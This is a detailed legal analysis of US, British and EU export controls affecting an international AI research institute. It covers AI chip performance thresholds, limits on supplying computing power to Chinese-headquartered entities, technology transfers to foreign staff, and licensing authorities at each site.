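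A U.S. person needs a license for certain activities that support nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or the military-intelligence services of some countries. Most AI research involves none of these activities. But if a Chinese military-intelligence agency asks the London office to adapt a French open model for analyzing intercepted messages, an American on the team may need a license to work on it, even if the model is outside the EAR.

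The limits on helping advanced chip plants in China could affect a lab that sells software for finding chip defects. An American in Paris who arranged delivery of that software to such a plant might need a license even if French colleagues wrote all of it. The exclusion for people who work for US or certain allied organizations might cover the American, but Kelley Drye's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* explains that a US company can't use the exclusion for its own activities.

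The Treasury Department administers comprehensive embargoes against Cuba and Iran, separate from the EAR, that also restrict what US citizens may do abroad. If the London office plans a joint project with an Iranian university, the office's American staff need advice on those rules before they join, even if the project uses only open weights.

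## Getting advanced chips to each site

Under US law, whether the institute can buy a chip depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and which organizations will own it or use its computing power. The nationality of the Chinese citizen on the institute's staff has no effect on the purchase, although she may need a license to read the chip's design documents.

### How the list scores a chip

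ECCN 3A090 sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. TPP is twice the number of these steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The formula doubles the number of steps because makers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The advertised trillions of operations per second therefore already include the doubling, and multiplying them by the bit length gives the TPP.

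Most AI chips can handle numbers of several lengths, and the score that counts is the highest one the chip gets at any length. Data sheets tend to advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data, a shortcut called sparsity. The list uses the speed without sparsity, which is usually half the advertised speed.

The data sheet for the H100 SXM, the main version of the chip, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 989.5 trillion without. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same for 8-bit operations, because the chip performs twice as many per second at half the bit length.

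The B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra generation, does about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 40,000, and 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a score of 60,000. Its TPP is the higher score. In January 2026 Nvidia gave the 4-bit training speed of its Rubin chip as 35,000 trillion operations per second, which would mean a TPP of 140,000.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the paragraph for the most powerful chips, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4, and it easily meets both tests. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a range of weaker data-center chips.

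The density test covers smaller chips. Without it, a buyer who couldn't get one chip with a TPP of 16,000 could order four with a TPP of 4,000 and connect them. With the test, a 4,000-TPP chip measuring 400 square millimeters has a density of 10 and falls under 3A090.a. BIS added the test in October 2023. Under the original 2022 entry, whether a chip was controlled also depended on how fast it exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections and the same computing power.

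ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip. The chips' performance scores are not added together, so a server with eight H100s falls under the same paragraph as a server with one. Servers with encryption functions often carry another code, such as 5A992.z, but the advanced-chip controls still apply to them.

### Delivery to the four sites

In California, the institute can buy its 2,000 chips without an export license, because a delivery inside the United States is not an export.

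Getting chips to London or Paris is nearly as easy. The destination-based license requirement covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five countries that BIS added in November, but not Britain or France. (Cyprus is in the EU but has long appeared in Group D:5, so a lab considering a site there should check its current status first.) The seller will still ask who owns the institute and who will use the chips. The list of covered countries could also grow, since the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary designate more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

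Singapore is the difficult site because, since 19 November, the institute has needed a license to send any H100-class chip there. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil could be diverted to someone other than the declared buyer. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes one of the companies behind this concern. Singapore-based Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across Southeast Asia, and US and Singaporean authorities are now looking into it.

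The requirement applies to chips moving to these countries or within them, so the institute can't avoid it by buying used chips from a reseller in Singapore or shipping its own from London. Chips that come directly from the factory in Taiwan also need a license, because of the direct-product rule. If the institute already had a cluster running in Singapore on 19 November, it can keep using it, since nothing is being exported or transferred. Morrison Foerster also mentions a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit.

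The 90-day period is for data centers that already serve Chinese customers. Exporters did not have 90 days before they needed licenses for Singapore, although some early news reports gave that impression.

### The exclusion for US companies

No license is needed to ship the chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exclusion comes with a reporting duty, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever ships the chips must file the report.

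Our institute has its headquarters elsewhere, so it doesn't qualify. We would not place the order through its California subsidiary without asking BIS first. The subsidiary could say that its own headquarters is in the United States, and that may be right under the wording of BIS's summary. But if the institute in Singapore will run the chips, BIS could easily treat it as the real end user.

Renting is more promising, because a US cloud company can bring chips into its Singapore data center under the exclusion and sell computing time to the institute, which never receives a chip. The institute should avoid taking over the servers and running them itself, since it would then look much more like the recipient. Renting also gives the institute less control, and the cloud company may not give researchers access to the hardware when they need to trace a fault inside it.

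### The headquarters test for buying chips

The headquarters test, which covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, applies to deliveries of these chips anywhere outside the United States. BIS introduced it on 17 November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS declined to enforce that rule, exporters began to wonder whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the test predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry.

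BIS wrote that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" did not have to stop using or servicing chips that such companies already had in data centers abroad, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the guidance doesn't define the term. A lab that rents from such an operator should plan for the possibility that BIS will change this policy.

An export that requires a license may still be approved. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips to China and Macau, under certain conditions. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same total processing performance (TPP), so the US government has been willing to consider allowing exports of chips in our institute's class even to China.

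### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

Until November, a data center in a country such as Malaysia could lawfully order the chips and sell computing time on them to a Chinese company that couldn't buy them, because BIS had taken the view since 2009 that supplying computing power is not an export.

The new section 744.24 closes much of this route. It requires a supplier to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows that the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case.

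The control covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not the high-bandwidth memory listed in 3A090.c. It applies equally in London, Paris and Singapore. A data center in California seems to be outside it, because the control governs exports and transfers abroad, and BIS refers to "overseas data centers".

Computing power counts if the data center provides it "to or for" the customer, directly or indirectly. If our institute's engineers trained a model on behalf of a company in Shenzhen, the computing power would be for that company even though the company never logged in. It is less clear whether computing power counts when a Chinese company sends questions to a model that the institute hosts. The chips do work for the company each time the model answers, but few people would call that renting a data center.

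#### Linked sites

The rule adds up the computing power of data centers that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings.

If the institute gives a Chinese partner 500 H100s in London and 500 in Paris, each half comes to 7,916,000 TPP, which is below the threshold, but the total of 15,832,000 is above it. The institute probably needs a license if the two clusters share a job queue and keep copies of the same data, but probably not if they run separately. An ordinary internet connection between two offices shouldn't be enough to link the clusters, but many labs build their clusters to work together for convenience, and those labs need to check whether their combined total exceeds the threshold.

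#### Later changes of use

The institute could buy its chips in December with no plans for a Chinese partner, then take one on the following summer. No chips would move, but the EAR treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. If the partner gets more than 12,000,000 TPP, the institute itself needs a license before the work starts, even if it was not a party to the original export.

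This makes the rule much more relevant to a research lab than it first appears. The chip maker's lawyers handle the license question when the chips are sold, but a research manager could later break US export law just by signing a collaboration agreement.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out must get a license by about 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

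### How much a Chinese partner could use

The institute's 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 31,664,000, well above 12,000,000. But its own use doesn't count, only what it supplies to organizations covered by the test.

A Chinese partner could use 757 of the chips, or about 38 percent of the cluster, without triggering the control. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832, so a 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656, above the 12,000,000 threshold. The PCIe version of the H100, a slower card that fits in ordinary servers, has a TPP of about 12,100, so the partner could use 991 of them.

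The threshold allows far fewer of the newer chips. The limit is 200 for B300s, whose combined TPP of exactly 12,000,000 meets the threshold but does not exceed it. For Rubin, at a TPP of 140,000 per chip, the limit would be 85. TPP overstates the power of these smaller clusters because much of it comes from 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit work, 200 B300s are about a third slower than 757 H100s. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, a partner that needs 16-bit arithmetic will be able to do less under it as the institute upgrades.

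For most academic work, 757 H100s are plenty, but they are far too few to train a leading model. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old entry for model weights.

The institute should leave a margin below the limit and enforce it in the software that assigns jobs to chips. If it has two Chinese partners with 400 chips each, it should add their totals together, because the rule refers to "companies" in the plural and the combined total would be 12,665,600.

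The lab should also watch for short bursts of heavy chip use. TPP measures speed, so a partner that uses 700 chips all year stays below the threshold, while one that borrows 1,000 for a single night appears to cross it, even though the first does hundreds of times as much computing. BIS may not have intended this result, but a lab can't assume that.

#### Employees do not count toward the limit

The Chinese citizen on the institute's staff can use all 2,000 chips for her work, in London, Paris or Singapore, because the institute is the one receiving the computing power and its headquarters is not in China. The answer would be the same if half the staff were Chinese, or if she logged in from Shanghai, as long as she downloaded no controlled files there.

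By contrast, a German engineer who works for a Chinese company and runs its jobs on the cluster uses up part of the 757. People with two employers are harder to classify. If a visiting professor from a Chinese university works on the institute's own project, the computing power is arguably for the institute, but if she runs experiments for her laboratory at home, it is for the university. The institute should have each visitor state in writing which project an account is for, and check the statement against the jobs run on that account.

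| Site | The institute buys 2,000 chips | A Chinese company's local office buys them | The institute supplies a Chinese company with more than 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No license | No license under the headquarters test | Apparently outside the control |
| London | No license | License | License |
| Paris | No license | License | License |
| Singapore | License | License | License, even if the chips arrived before November |

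The table leaves out the Entity List and the controls on military and weapons uses, which can require a license at any of these sites.

### Universities, government institutes and treaty bodies

BIS wrote the headquarters test with companies in mind, and it fits other organizations less well. The November rule's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, but its explanation of section 744.24 refers to "an entity" that is headquartered there or has an ultimate parent company there.

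Our institute should count Chinese universities toward the limit. Few people would call a public university in Beijing a company, but it is certainly an entity, and the case for leaving it outside the control is weak. The government says it worries that large amounts of computing power will support military and intelligence work, and some Chinese universities do military research. A joint college that a British and a Chinese university run in Suzhou probably counts too, because it has its own seat in China, whatever the British partner's share.

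The test is easier to apply to government institutes. A British government laboratory passes because it has its headquarters in Britain and no parent company. A Chinese state laboratory fails, and it would be strange if being owned by a ministry rather than a company exempted it from the control.

A body that several countries create by treaty has no national parent. Suppose our institute were such a body, with headquarters in Geneva and China among its thirty members. It could buy chips for London without a license, because its headquarters would be in Switzerland and a member state is not a parent company. It could also let Chinese citizens on its own staff use the chips. But treaty bodies often let research groups from member countries use their facilities. If groups from Chinese universities together had more than 12,000,000 TPP, the computing power would be for those universities, even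 though China is a member.

When an international organization buys advanced chips, the location of its headquarters can matter more than its membership. Dozens of governments own the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, including those of Britain, Germany, France and Singapore, but its headquarters are in Beijing. Under a literal reading of the export rules, a seller would need a license to supply 1,000 H100s to a London office of the bank. An international AI institute still choosing where to put its headquarters should take this into account.

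The same reading of "company" that brings the Beijing bank under the control could also let a treaty body based in Washington, such as the World Bank, receive chips in Singapore under the exclusion for US companies. That seems an odd advantage to give an organization that belongs to nearly every country. Until BIS clarifies the term, the cautious approach is to read it broadly when it imposes a license requirement and narrowly when it removes one.

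Many treaty bodies have immunity from lawsuits in their host country. This won't help them much in getting chips, since the chip maker has no immunity and won't ship without a license.

### The case for the rule and its critics

The government mainly argues that the data-center control is consistent with its existing rules. It already required a license to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, and BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of that requirement. A company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns, so if the government is right to restrict sales, it is hard to see why it should ignore rentals.

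It is less certain whether the control will work. In January, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that it is virtually impossible to stop prohibited users from reaching chips through the cloud (CNAS, 2026). It was criticizing the new policy on H200 sales, which relies on Chinese companies such as Alibaba to screen their own customers. The November rule is better in this respect because data centers outside China do much of the checking, and they have less reason to protect a Chinese client. But a front company can still hide who is behind it. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated data centers, which would be inconvenient for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one.

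For Singapore, Garekar expects a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-US operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The government can argue that US companies are easier to inspect and prosecute. But diversion isn't limited to foreign companies, and Super Micro, a US server supplier, is under scrutiny in both countries. A British or German lab with a clean record now faces a hurdle in Singapore that a US lab with the same record does not, which looks at least partly like industrial policy.

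Others object that BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before anyone outside the government could comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to do this. A reasonable defense is that advance notice would have given buyers months to stockpile chips.

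The rule's authorship is more unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This probably doesn't invalidate the rule, because BIS issued it. But exporters usually take their questions to BIS's staff, who may find it harder to explain a rule they didn't write.

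Morrison Foerster also expects disputes about the past. It says the rule makes significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before November. Those operators could cite BIS's own opinions since 2009. The legal basis for the 90-day deadline is also open to question, because it is not obvious what there is to license if a data center's chips arrived lawfully and their use hasn't changed. That may be why BIS threatens operators who miss the deadline with future restrictions, which it could impose through the Entity List without proving a violation.

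The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus their comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A research institute could also usefully ask for a definition of "company" that makes clear whether it covers universities and treaty bodies, and for a way of measuring computing power over time, so that a brief peak doesn't count for more than a year of steady use.

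## A site in the United Kingdom

The institute can ship its chips to London without a US license, but its London staff must also follow British export law. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* lists the three main sources of that law. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers impose controls, and the Export Control Order 2008 contains many of the detailed rules. The main list of dual-use items is in Regulation 428/2009, an EU law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current regulation instead, so a Belfast office would be subject to different rules from a London one.

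The UK government's Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) handles license applications. Exporting a controlled item without a license is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A 2026 notice in the government's *Notices to exporters* is about a director who went to jail for an illegal export.

### No deemed exports

The UK has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. *Export controls applying to academic research*, guidance from ECJU, states that the recipient's nationality is not a factor in whether export controls apply. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national is not an export if the whole transfer takes place in the UK. ECJU wrote this guidance for universities, but the rule does not depend on the employer being one.

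The Chinese citizen can therefore read the chip maker's confidential design document at her desk in London without a British license. If a British colleague opens the same document on a trip to Madrid, the technology has left the country, and the institute may need a license.

Like the US exemption for advanced-chip technology, this leaves a gap, because an engineer can later go abroad and describe a design from memory. But the British approach spares employers from judging which foreign staff might pass on a secret. The government does some of that screening itself before people arrive.

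### The exception for weapons of mass destruction

British law controls some transfers inside the country if they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them. According to ECJU's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*, Articles 10 and 11 of the 2008 Order cover transfers of WMD-related software and technology within the UK, or by a UK person from outside it. The University of Portsmouth's *Export controls guidance* explains that a transfer within the UK, including teaching, needs a license when someone knows that the final use is WMD-related and outside the country.

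The university's summary covers only people who know of a WMD use, but ECJU also expects anyone who suspects one to contact it. A lab with a serious suspicion should stop the transfer and consult ECJU.

These controls cover unlisted items and apply whatever the recipient's nationality. If a visitor reveals that he wants the institute's unpublished protein-design model for a weapons program abroad, giving him the weights in London requires a license, even if he is British. Advice can also require a license. Explaining over the phone from London how to repair equipment for that program is technical assistance, even if no document changes hands.

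The wording could also cover some defensive work, because ECJU's definition of WMD purposes includes detecting and identifying these weapons as well as making them. The institute is not assisting a weapons program when it tests whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. But if a foreign defense laboratory wants the unpublished results to improve its chemical detectors, the transfer might fall within the definition, and the institute should ask ECJU before sending them.

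The WMD rules follow UK persons around the world, so they also bind a British citizen who works at the California site.

### Email, laptops and shared servers

Outside the WMD rules, the need for a license depends mainly on whether listed technology leaves the country. The transfer can be physical or electronic, according to Northeastern University London's *Export Control Guidance* (2025). Emailing the chip design document from the London office to Paris is an export, even though both offices belong to the institute and US law requires no license for France. Taking the document there on a laptop is also an export, even if nobody else reads it.

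Regulation 428/2009 defines export to include making technology available in electronic form to people outside the territory. If the London office puts the document in a shared folder that staff in Singapore can access, it may have exported the document before anyone there opens it. US law is more lenient, because potential access alone is not a release. The US exclusion for encrypted files may not apply in Britain.

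Under the regulation, describing controlled technology over the phone to someone abroad can also be an export, but explaining it at a whiteboard in London is not.

A UK person abroad generally needs no British license to send technology from there, unless it is for WMD, according to ECJU's *Export of technology*. Local law still applies. A British engineer in Singapore could send a file already there to Paris without asking ECJU, but fetching one from London first may require a license.

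Fieldfisher's *Updated UK guidance on export controls* explains that nobody needs a license to send the minimum technology required to install, operate, maintain or repair goods if the goods are uncontrolled, or if the government has already authorized their export to the same destination and for the same use. This exception would help if the institute moved servers from London to Paris under a British license and then sent the maintenance instructions. It might not help if the Paris servers came straight from the factory, because Britain never authorized their export.

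### Drafts and basic research

Technology in the public domain needs no license, so all four researchers can use openly published weights and share them abroad. British law is stricter than US law about unpublished papers. A draft sent to reviewers can already be outside the EAR, but ECJU considers research to be in the public domain only once the public can get it. Until a paper containing controlled technology is published, the institute needs a license to send it to a reviewer in Boston.

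Britain also exempts basic scientific research, which ECJU defines as work done solely to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts. It must not aim at a specific practical goal or address a specific technical problem. ECJU suggests checking the technology readiness level, a scale of how close a technology is to use. Research at about levels 1 to 3 is more likely to qualify, as is research whose only planned output is a peer-reviewed journal article.

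The US exclusion for fundamental research depends largely on freedom to publish, so it can cover applied engineering, while the British exclusion depends on the purpose of the work. Under the British rule, a study of why neural networks learn certain patterns could qualify, but tracing a fault in the institute's chips could not, even if the engineers plan to publish the findings. Fieldfisher gives commercially sponsored research with a practical purpose as an example of work that is not basic research.

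### AI chips on the British list

Britain added its first export-control entry for AI chips in 2024, along with controls on quantum computers, semiconductor equipment and other emerging technologies. *NTE 2024/04* (2024), the government's notice to exporters, describes these as controls that Britain and like-minded countries had committed to introduce.

As set out in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, the 2024 entry covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That left out Nvidia's H800. In March 2025 the government announced a change to target the chips "most suitable for AI training", according to Strong & Herd's copy of the notice, *NTE 2025/06* (2025). The change took effect on 20 May 2025 under regulations described in *NTE 2025/13* (2025).

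On 16 December 2025 the chips moved to a new entry, 3A501.a.16. *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that the government wanted the list in Great Britain to match the EU list that applies in Northern Ireland. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) of that date no longer has the condition about connection speed and includes any chip with a TPP of at least 6,000.

The British threshold is well below the H100's TPP of 15,832 but above the US threshold of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 could therefore need a US license for some destinations without falling under the British entry.

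An example in the British list seems to be wrong. A technical note states that a chip can meet the 6,000 threshold with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but 300 times 16 is 4,800, which is the US threshold. The right figure would be 375 trillion. The drafters may have adapted an American example without updating one of the numbers. This doesn't affect an H100, but the exporter of a chip that falls between the two figures should ask ECJU which one it applies.

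Entry 4A507 covers computers that contain these chips. The related technology entry, 4E001.a, covers information for developing, producing or using those computers, and the list defines "use" to include installation, maintenance and repair. The US entry for computer technology doesn't cover their use, so a confidential server manual exported from London could need a British license but not a US one. The British control covers only information that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, so it would not apply to an ordinary guide to replacing a fan.

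The design documents for the chips themselves should fall under 3E001, the general entry for technology to develop or produce listed electronics. A separate entry, 3E505, covers technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors. Its 2024 version excluded every process design kit, a software tool that a chip manufacturer gives to its customers' designers. Since December 2025 the exclusion has not covered kits that include libraries for certain listed chips. This matters for a lab that designs its own AI chip in London and shares the kit with engineers abroad, but not for one that only buys chips.

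The threshold for quantum computers depends on both size and accuracy. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, is on the list only if its two-qubit operations have an average error of at most one in 10,000. A machine with 2,000 or more working qubits is on the list regardless of its error rate.

The list may have changed again this month. In October, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced planned updates to controls, including those on "advanced computing technologies". The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November and expected them to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice, copied in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Neither version gives new thresholds for chips, so the institute should check the amended entries before relying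 on the figure of 6,000.

### Model weights

The British list's computer category has no entry for model weights. Britain also has no equivalent of EAR99. Weights that are not on the British list need no license unless an end-use control or sanctions apply. The London office could normally send its own unpublished weights to Paris without asking ECJU for a license.

Specialized hacking models are a possible exception. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose model that is good at finding security flaws probably doesn't fit, because nobody designed it specially for that purpose. A model that the institute has trained further to write and deliver attacks comes closer to fitting that description.

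Even then, UK law is as unclear as US law on whether weights are software. The military section of the British list defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, which is a poor description of weights. The safest course is to treat the specialized model as controlled when sending it abroad. ECJU temporarily paused its service for classifying items in October 2026, so the institute may have to classify the model itself and record its reasons.

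### Open licenses and government warnings

For many exports the institute won't have to apply for an individual license because it can use an open general export license, a standing permission for companies that register and meet its conditions. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items* describes one that began on 25 June 2026 and covers destinations including EU member states, the United States, Canada and Japan. Squire Patton Boggs explains that this license added Singapore and South Korea as destinations.

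This license might cover the chip documents that London wants to send to Paris, but a license for a destination doesn't necessarily cover every controlled item, so the institute should check the license's list of items first. The institute can't use an open license when the WMD controls apply.

The government can also require a license for a particular export by warning the exporter. Under a rule in force since 12 May 2026, it can do this if there is a risk that goods or related technology will reach a sanctioned country through another country, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls*. The power resembles a US is-informed letter, but it concerns exports that might be diverted. It would therefore be a poor basis for an order like the one against Anthropic, which restricted foreign employees in the company's own offices.

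Ministers could try to write a new control for that purpose, but section 8 of the 2002 Act bars new controls from interfering with communication in the ordinary course of scientific research unless the interference is necessary. A ban on showing a model to any foreign researcher in Britain would be hard to justify under that test.

### The Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Nationality does matter for the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which is separate from export licensing. Some foreign nationals need an ATAS certificate before they can study certain sensitive subjects at postgraduate level in the UK. The Foreign Office runs the scheme, which also covers researchers on several types of work visa. Officials check whether the person's work could contribute to weapons programs.

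ATAS has exempted citizens of EU countries, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and a few other countries. The German researcher should therefore need no certificate, and neither should the Iran-born researcher if she applies as a Canadian. The Chinese and Indian citizens may both need one. The Indian citizen's US permanent residence doesn't exempt her, because the exemption depends on citizenship.

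AI research can fall within the sensitive subjects. The scheme mostly affects universities, but it can also apply to other employers that sponsor visas for research at PhD level or above. Our institute should assume that the scheme might apply to it and check the current visa guidance for each job.

A researcher who needs a certificate must get it before applying for the visa. This can add weeks, so she should apply for the certificate as soon as she has an offer. A refusal can end the appointment. The check concerns the research she describes in her application, so a later move to a very different project may require a new certificate. It doesn't determine which files she may open at work.

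### Licensing weights and selling a stake

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the government can review deals that might harm national security, and block them or impose conditions. The Act covers stakes in companies and assets, including information and techniques with economic value, so it could cover unpublished weights. If the institute licensed its weights to a partner, ministers could review the deal even if no export license was needed. In 2022 ministers stopped a Chinese company from licensing vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. The Act is unlikely to affect an employee who studies the weights for her job, because she acquires no rights over them.

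A partner buying a stake in the lab, whether British or foreign, may have to notify the government in advance. This applies to stakes of more than 25 percent in companies that do certain kinds of work in sensitive sectors, and a deal completed without the required approval is void. The sectors include AI and *Computing hardware*, which is defined to include creating or owning low-level code that can control how processing units operate. An AI lab that writes such code for its own cluster should check both definitions.

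### The four researchers in London

Under British export law alone, none of the sixteen person-task pairs needs a license as long as the work stays in London, assuming nobody has a WMD purpose and no sanctions apply. The answers are the same for all four people, so the table compares tasks and adds what happens if someone in London shares the material with a colleague in Paris.

| Task | British law: work stays in London | British law: London shares the material with Paris | US law added in London |
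|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model | No license | No license for ordinary questions and answers | No license under the general rules |
| Studying its raw weights | No license | Normally no license, as weights have no entry of their own | No license if the weights are EAR99 |
| Studying open weights | No license | No license: public domain | Outside the EAR |
| Using chip design information | No license | License, possibly an open one | No license for three of the four, or for the Chinese citizen if the chip exemption still stands |

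If the US exemption has ended, the institute can try to use the screening option for the Chinese citizen. It would have to keep the document from her until the screening was complete, even though British law would not stop her from reading it.

Sending a query to a US model can export controlled technology from Britain. If the German researcher pastes a page of the chip document into a chat window, he sends it to a server in the United States. He may need a British license for that, although he was free to read the page at his desk.

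## A site in the European Union

If the institute opened its office in Paris instead of London, staff there could email a chip design to colleagues in Munich without an export license, because the EU's member states form a single territory for most export controls. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, which applies directly in every member state. National authorities issue the licenses, which the regulation calls authorizations, and each member state can add its own controls.

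### What counts as an export

Article 2 of the regulation (European Union, 2021) defines export in nearly the same way as British law, which comes from the previous EU regulation. Emails, phone calls and shared folders can count as exports if they make software or technology available outside the EU's customs territory. If the item is on Annex I, the EU's common list, the exporter needs a license.

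The regulation's recitals call for general licenses or a common interpretation for cloud uploads, but its articles don't settle how to treat these uploads. A cautious lab would keep controlled files on servers in the EU until its licensing authority explains its position.

The electronic part of the definition covers software and technology, and computing time seems to be neither. EU law therefore has no obvious equivalent of the US limit on how much computing power a data center can supply to Chinese companies. The US limit still applies to the institute's chips in Paris.

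### Moving files between member states

Most listed items can move within the EU without a license. The main exceptions are in Annex IV, a shorter list that mostly covers nuclear and missile items, stealth technology and some code-breaking equipment. An AI lab will rarely hold any of these.

A member state can also require a license when an item only passes through a second member state on its way out of the EU. This applies if:

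- the sender or the authority knows that the final destination is outside the EU;
- a direct export there would need a license, and no general or global license covers it;
- nobody will process the item in the second member state.

The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), which collects national measures, reports that Germany has adopted this rule and that the Netherlands can apply it in individual cases. France has not adopted it. If Munich emails the chip document to Paris knowing that Paris will forward it unchanged to Singapore, Munich may therefore need a German license for the first email.

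### Unlisted items

Under Article 4, a licensing authority can require a license for an item not listed in Annex I by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military items. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. This catch-all control resembles a US is-informed letter, but it could hardly support an order like the one against Anthropic, which covered every foreign user regardless of purpose.

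The regulation defines military use narrowly, as any of three activities: building the item into something on a member state's military list; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain listed items; or using unfinished products in a plant that makes listed items. Weights that steer a military drone fit this definition, but a language model that helps an army's supply staff write reports probably doesn't.

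It is also unclear whether China counts as a country under an arms embargo. The regulation covers embargoes based on a decision or common position of the EU's Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. But the EU's embargo on China dates from a 1989 political declaration by EU leaders. A lab with a Chinese partner should ask its licensing authority whether it considers China to be under an arms embargo.

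A similar control covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Under the regulation, these items must be specially designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose model should therefore fall outside the control, but a version that the institute has trained to pick out dissidents in intercepted messages might be covered.

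In fifteen member states and most of Belgium, an exporter needs a license for an unlisted item as soon as it has grounds to suspect that the item is intended for one of the Article 4 uses. France, Germany and the Netherlands have not adopted this rule.

### Who grants licenses

An exporter applies for an export license in the member state where it is established. The authority is the dual-use goods service (SBDU) in France and the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) in Germany. In the Netherlands, the foreign ministry and a customs office in Groningen share the work. A license from any of them is valid throughout the EU.

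An individual license covers one exporter and one recipient. A global license can cover several recipients and countries, but the exporter normally needs an internal compliance program to use one. Both usually last up to two years. The regulation sets no common deadline for deciding applications, so waiting times depend on national law and practice.

Where a file is stored can also affect a license application. Suppose the Munich office applies for an individual license to send Singapore a document stored on a server in Paris. BAFA must consult the French authority, which has ten working days to raise an objection, and any objection binds BAFA.

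### Helping a visitor from outside the EU

The regulation has no general deemed-export rule. Its closest equivalent is the control on technical assistance, which Article 2 defines as technical support for repairs, development, manufacture, assembly, testing, maintenance or any other technical service. Teaching, giving advice and passing on working skills all count, even when done by phone.

The control covers help provided from the EU into another country, and help an EU resident provides while abroad. It also covers help an EU resident gives, inside the EU, to "a resident of a third country temporarily present" there. In this last case, nothing crosses a border when the help is given.

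Suppose an engineer who lives in Shanghai spends two months at the Paris office, where a colleague teaches her to trace faults in an H100-class chip. She is a third-country resident on a temporary visit, and the chip is on Annex I. Article 8 still requires a license only if the French authority has informed the institute that the chips are or may be intended for one of the Article 4 uses. If the institute knows of such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. Otherwise the colleague can teach her without one.

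Under this wording, the test is what the items are for, not what the visitor will do with her new skills, which makes one version of this case difficult. The institute's chips serve harmless research, so if she plans to use the same skills on similar chips at a weapons laboratory, the institute could argue that its chips have no military purpose. We would not rely on that argument, since the training also relates to the weapons laboratory's chips.

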